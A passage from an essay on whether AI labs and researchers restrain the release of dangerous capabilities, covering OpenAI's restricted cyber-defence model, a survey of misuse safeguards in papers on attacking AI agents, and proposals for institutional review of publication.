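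But OpenAI had released the ordinary GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), recent tests suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. The version that OpenAI restricted had fewer safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also planned to admit more users than the 40 or so organisations with access to Mythos. OpenAI's approach was closer to the industry's usual practice of releasing models with safeguards than to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. The two companies seem to agree that some capabilities call for vetting, but not on which ones or how much business to give up.

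Academic work on the same danger is not very encouraging either. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, which have obvious potential for misuse. Of these, 31 (57%) acknowledged that potential, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or warning those affected. Authors who acknowledged the danger were, if anything, more likely to publish their code or prompts. They did so in 19 of 31 papers, compared with eight of the 23 that did not mention it.

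The numbers are small, and authors who publish an attack have more reason to explain themselves. Security researchers also traditionally publish attacks so that defenders can prepare, and many of these authors may have thought release was the responsible choice. Still, most of them took no precautions that a reader could see, even though the danger was obvious.

Competition could also make restraint harder as the stakes rise. In Sahoo and colleagues' model, everyone's restraint falls when unrestrained institutions gain a larger advantage. If the 0.8 in the formula became 1.6, institutions would settle at a restraint level of about 0.11 instead of 0.15. More dangerous machine learning models are often more valuable, so an advance that gives institutions more reason to be cautious can also give them more incentive not to be.

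Restraint does not have to come from the whole field, however. Shevlane concludes that company laboratories have more power over publication than anyone else, because they can tell their employees what not to release. If only a few laboratories can build the most dangerous models, their restraint may be enough, as long as nobody else can catch up. He tentatively proposes moving the work of building more capable systems into a regulated industry. Companies would keep new methods secret, and academics would concentrate on understanding the systems and making them safer.

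Several recent proposals likewise rely on institutions rather than on researchers' sense of obligation. Sahoo and colleagues want universities to create committees that can veto the transfer or use of research, but not its publication, and they want funders to make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some risks, such as biological ones, and proposes controlling access to AI scientists through the large amounts of computing power they need. Nishi and colleagues would require authors to tell the next conference confidentially about any earlier ethics flag. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without the paper's new reviewers seeing the earlier review.

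Leaving the decision to laboratories brings back what Crootof calls the pretext problem, in which a company exaggerates a danger to justify secrecy that suits it. She proposes that the company describe what the system can do and explain why it is withholding it. Others could then criticise weak reasons in public, and each case would make the norm clearer.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns this into a procedure for safety research. A committee would record who could misuse the work and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure to allow, and when to reconsider. It would disclose that the work was restricted and give the basic reasons, but withhold the dangerous content. OpenAI could have completed much of this record in February 2019, since it had named the misuses it feared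 and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. It could not have said how likely or serious the harm would be, which is what its critics most wanted to know.
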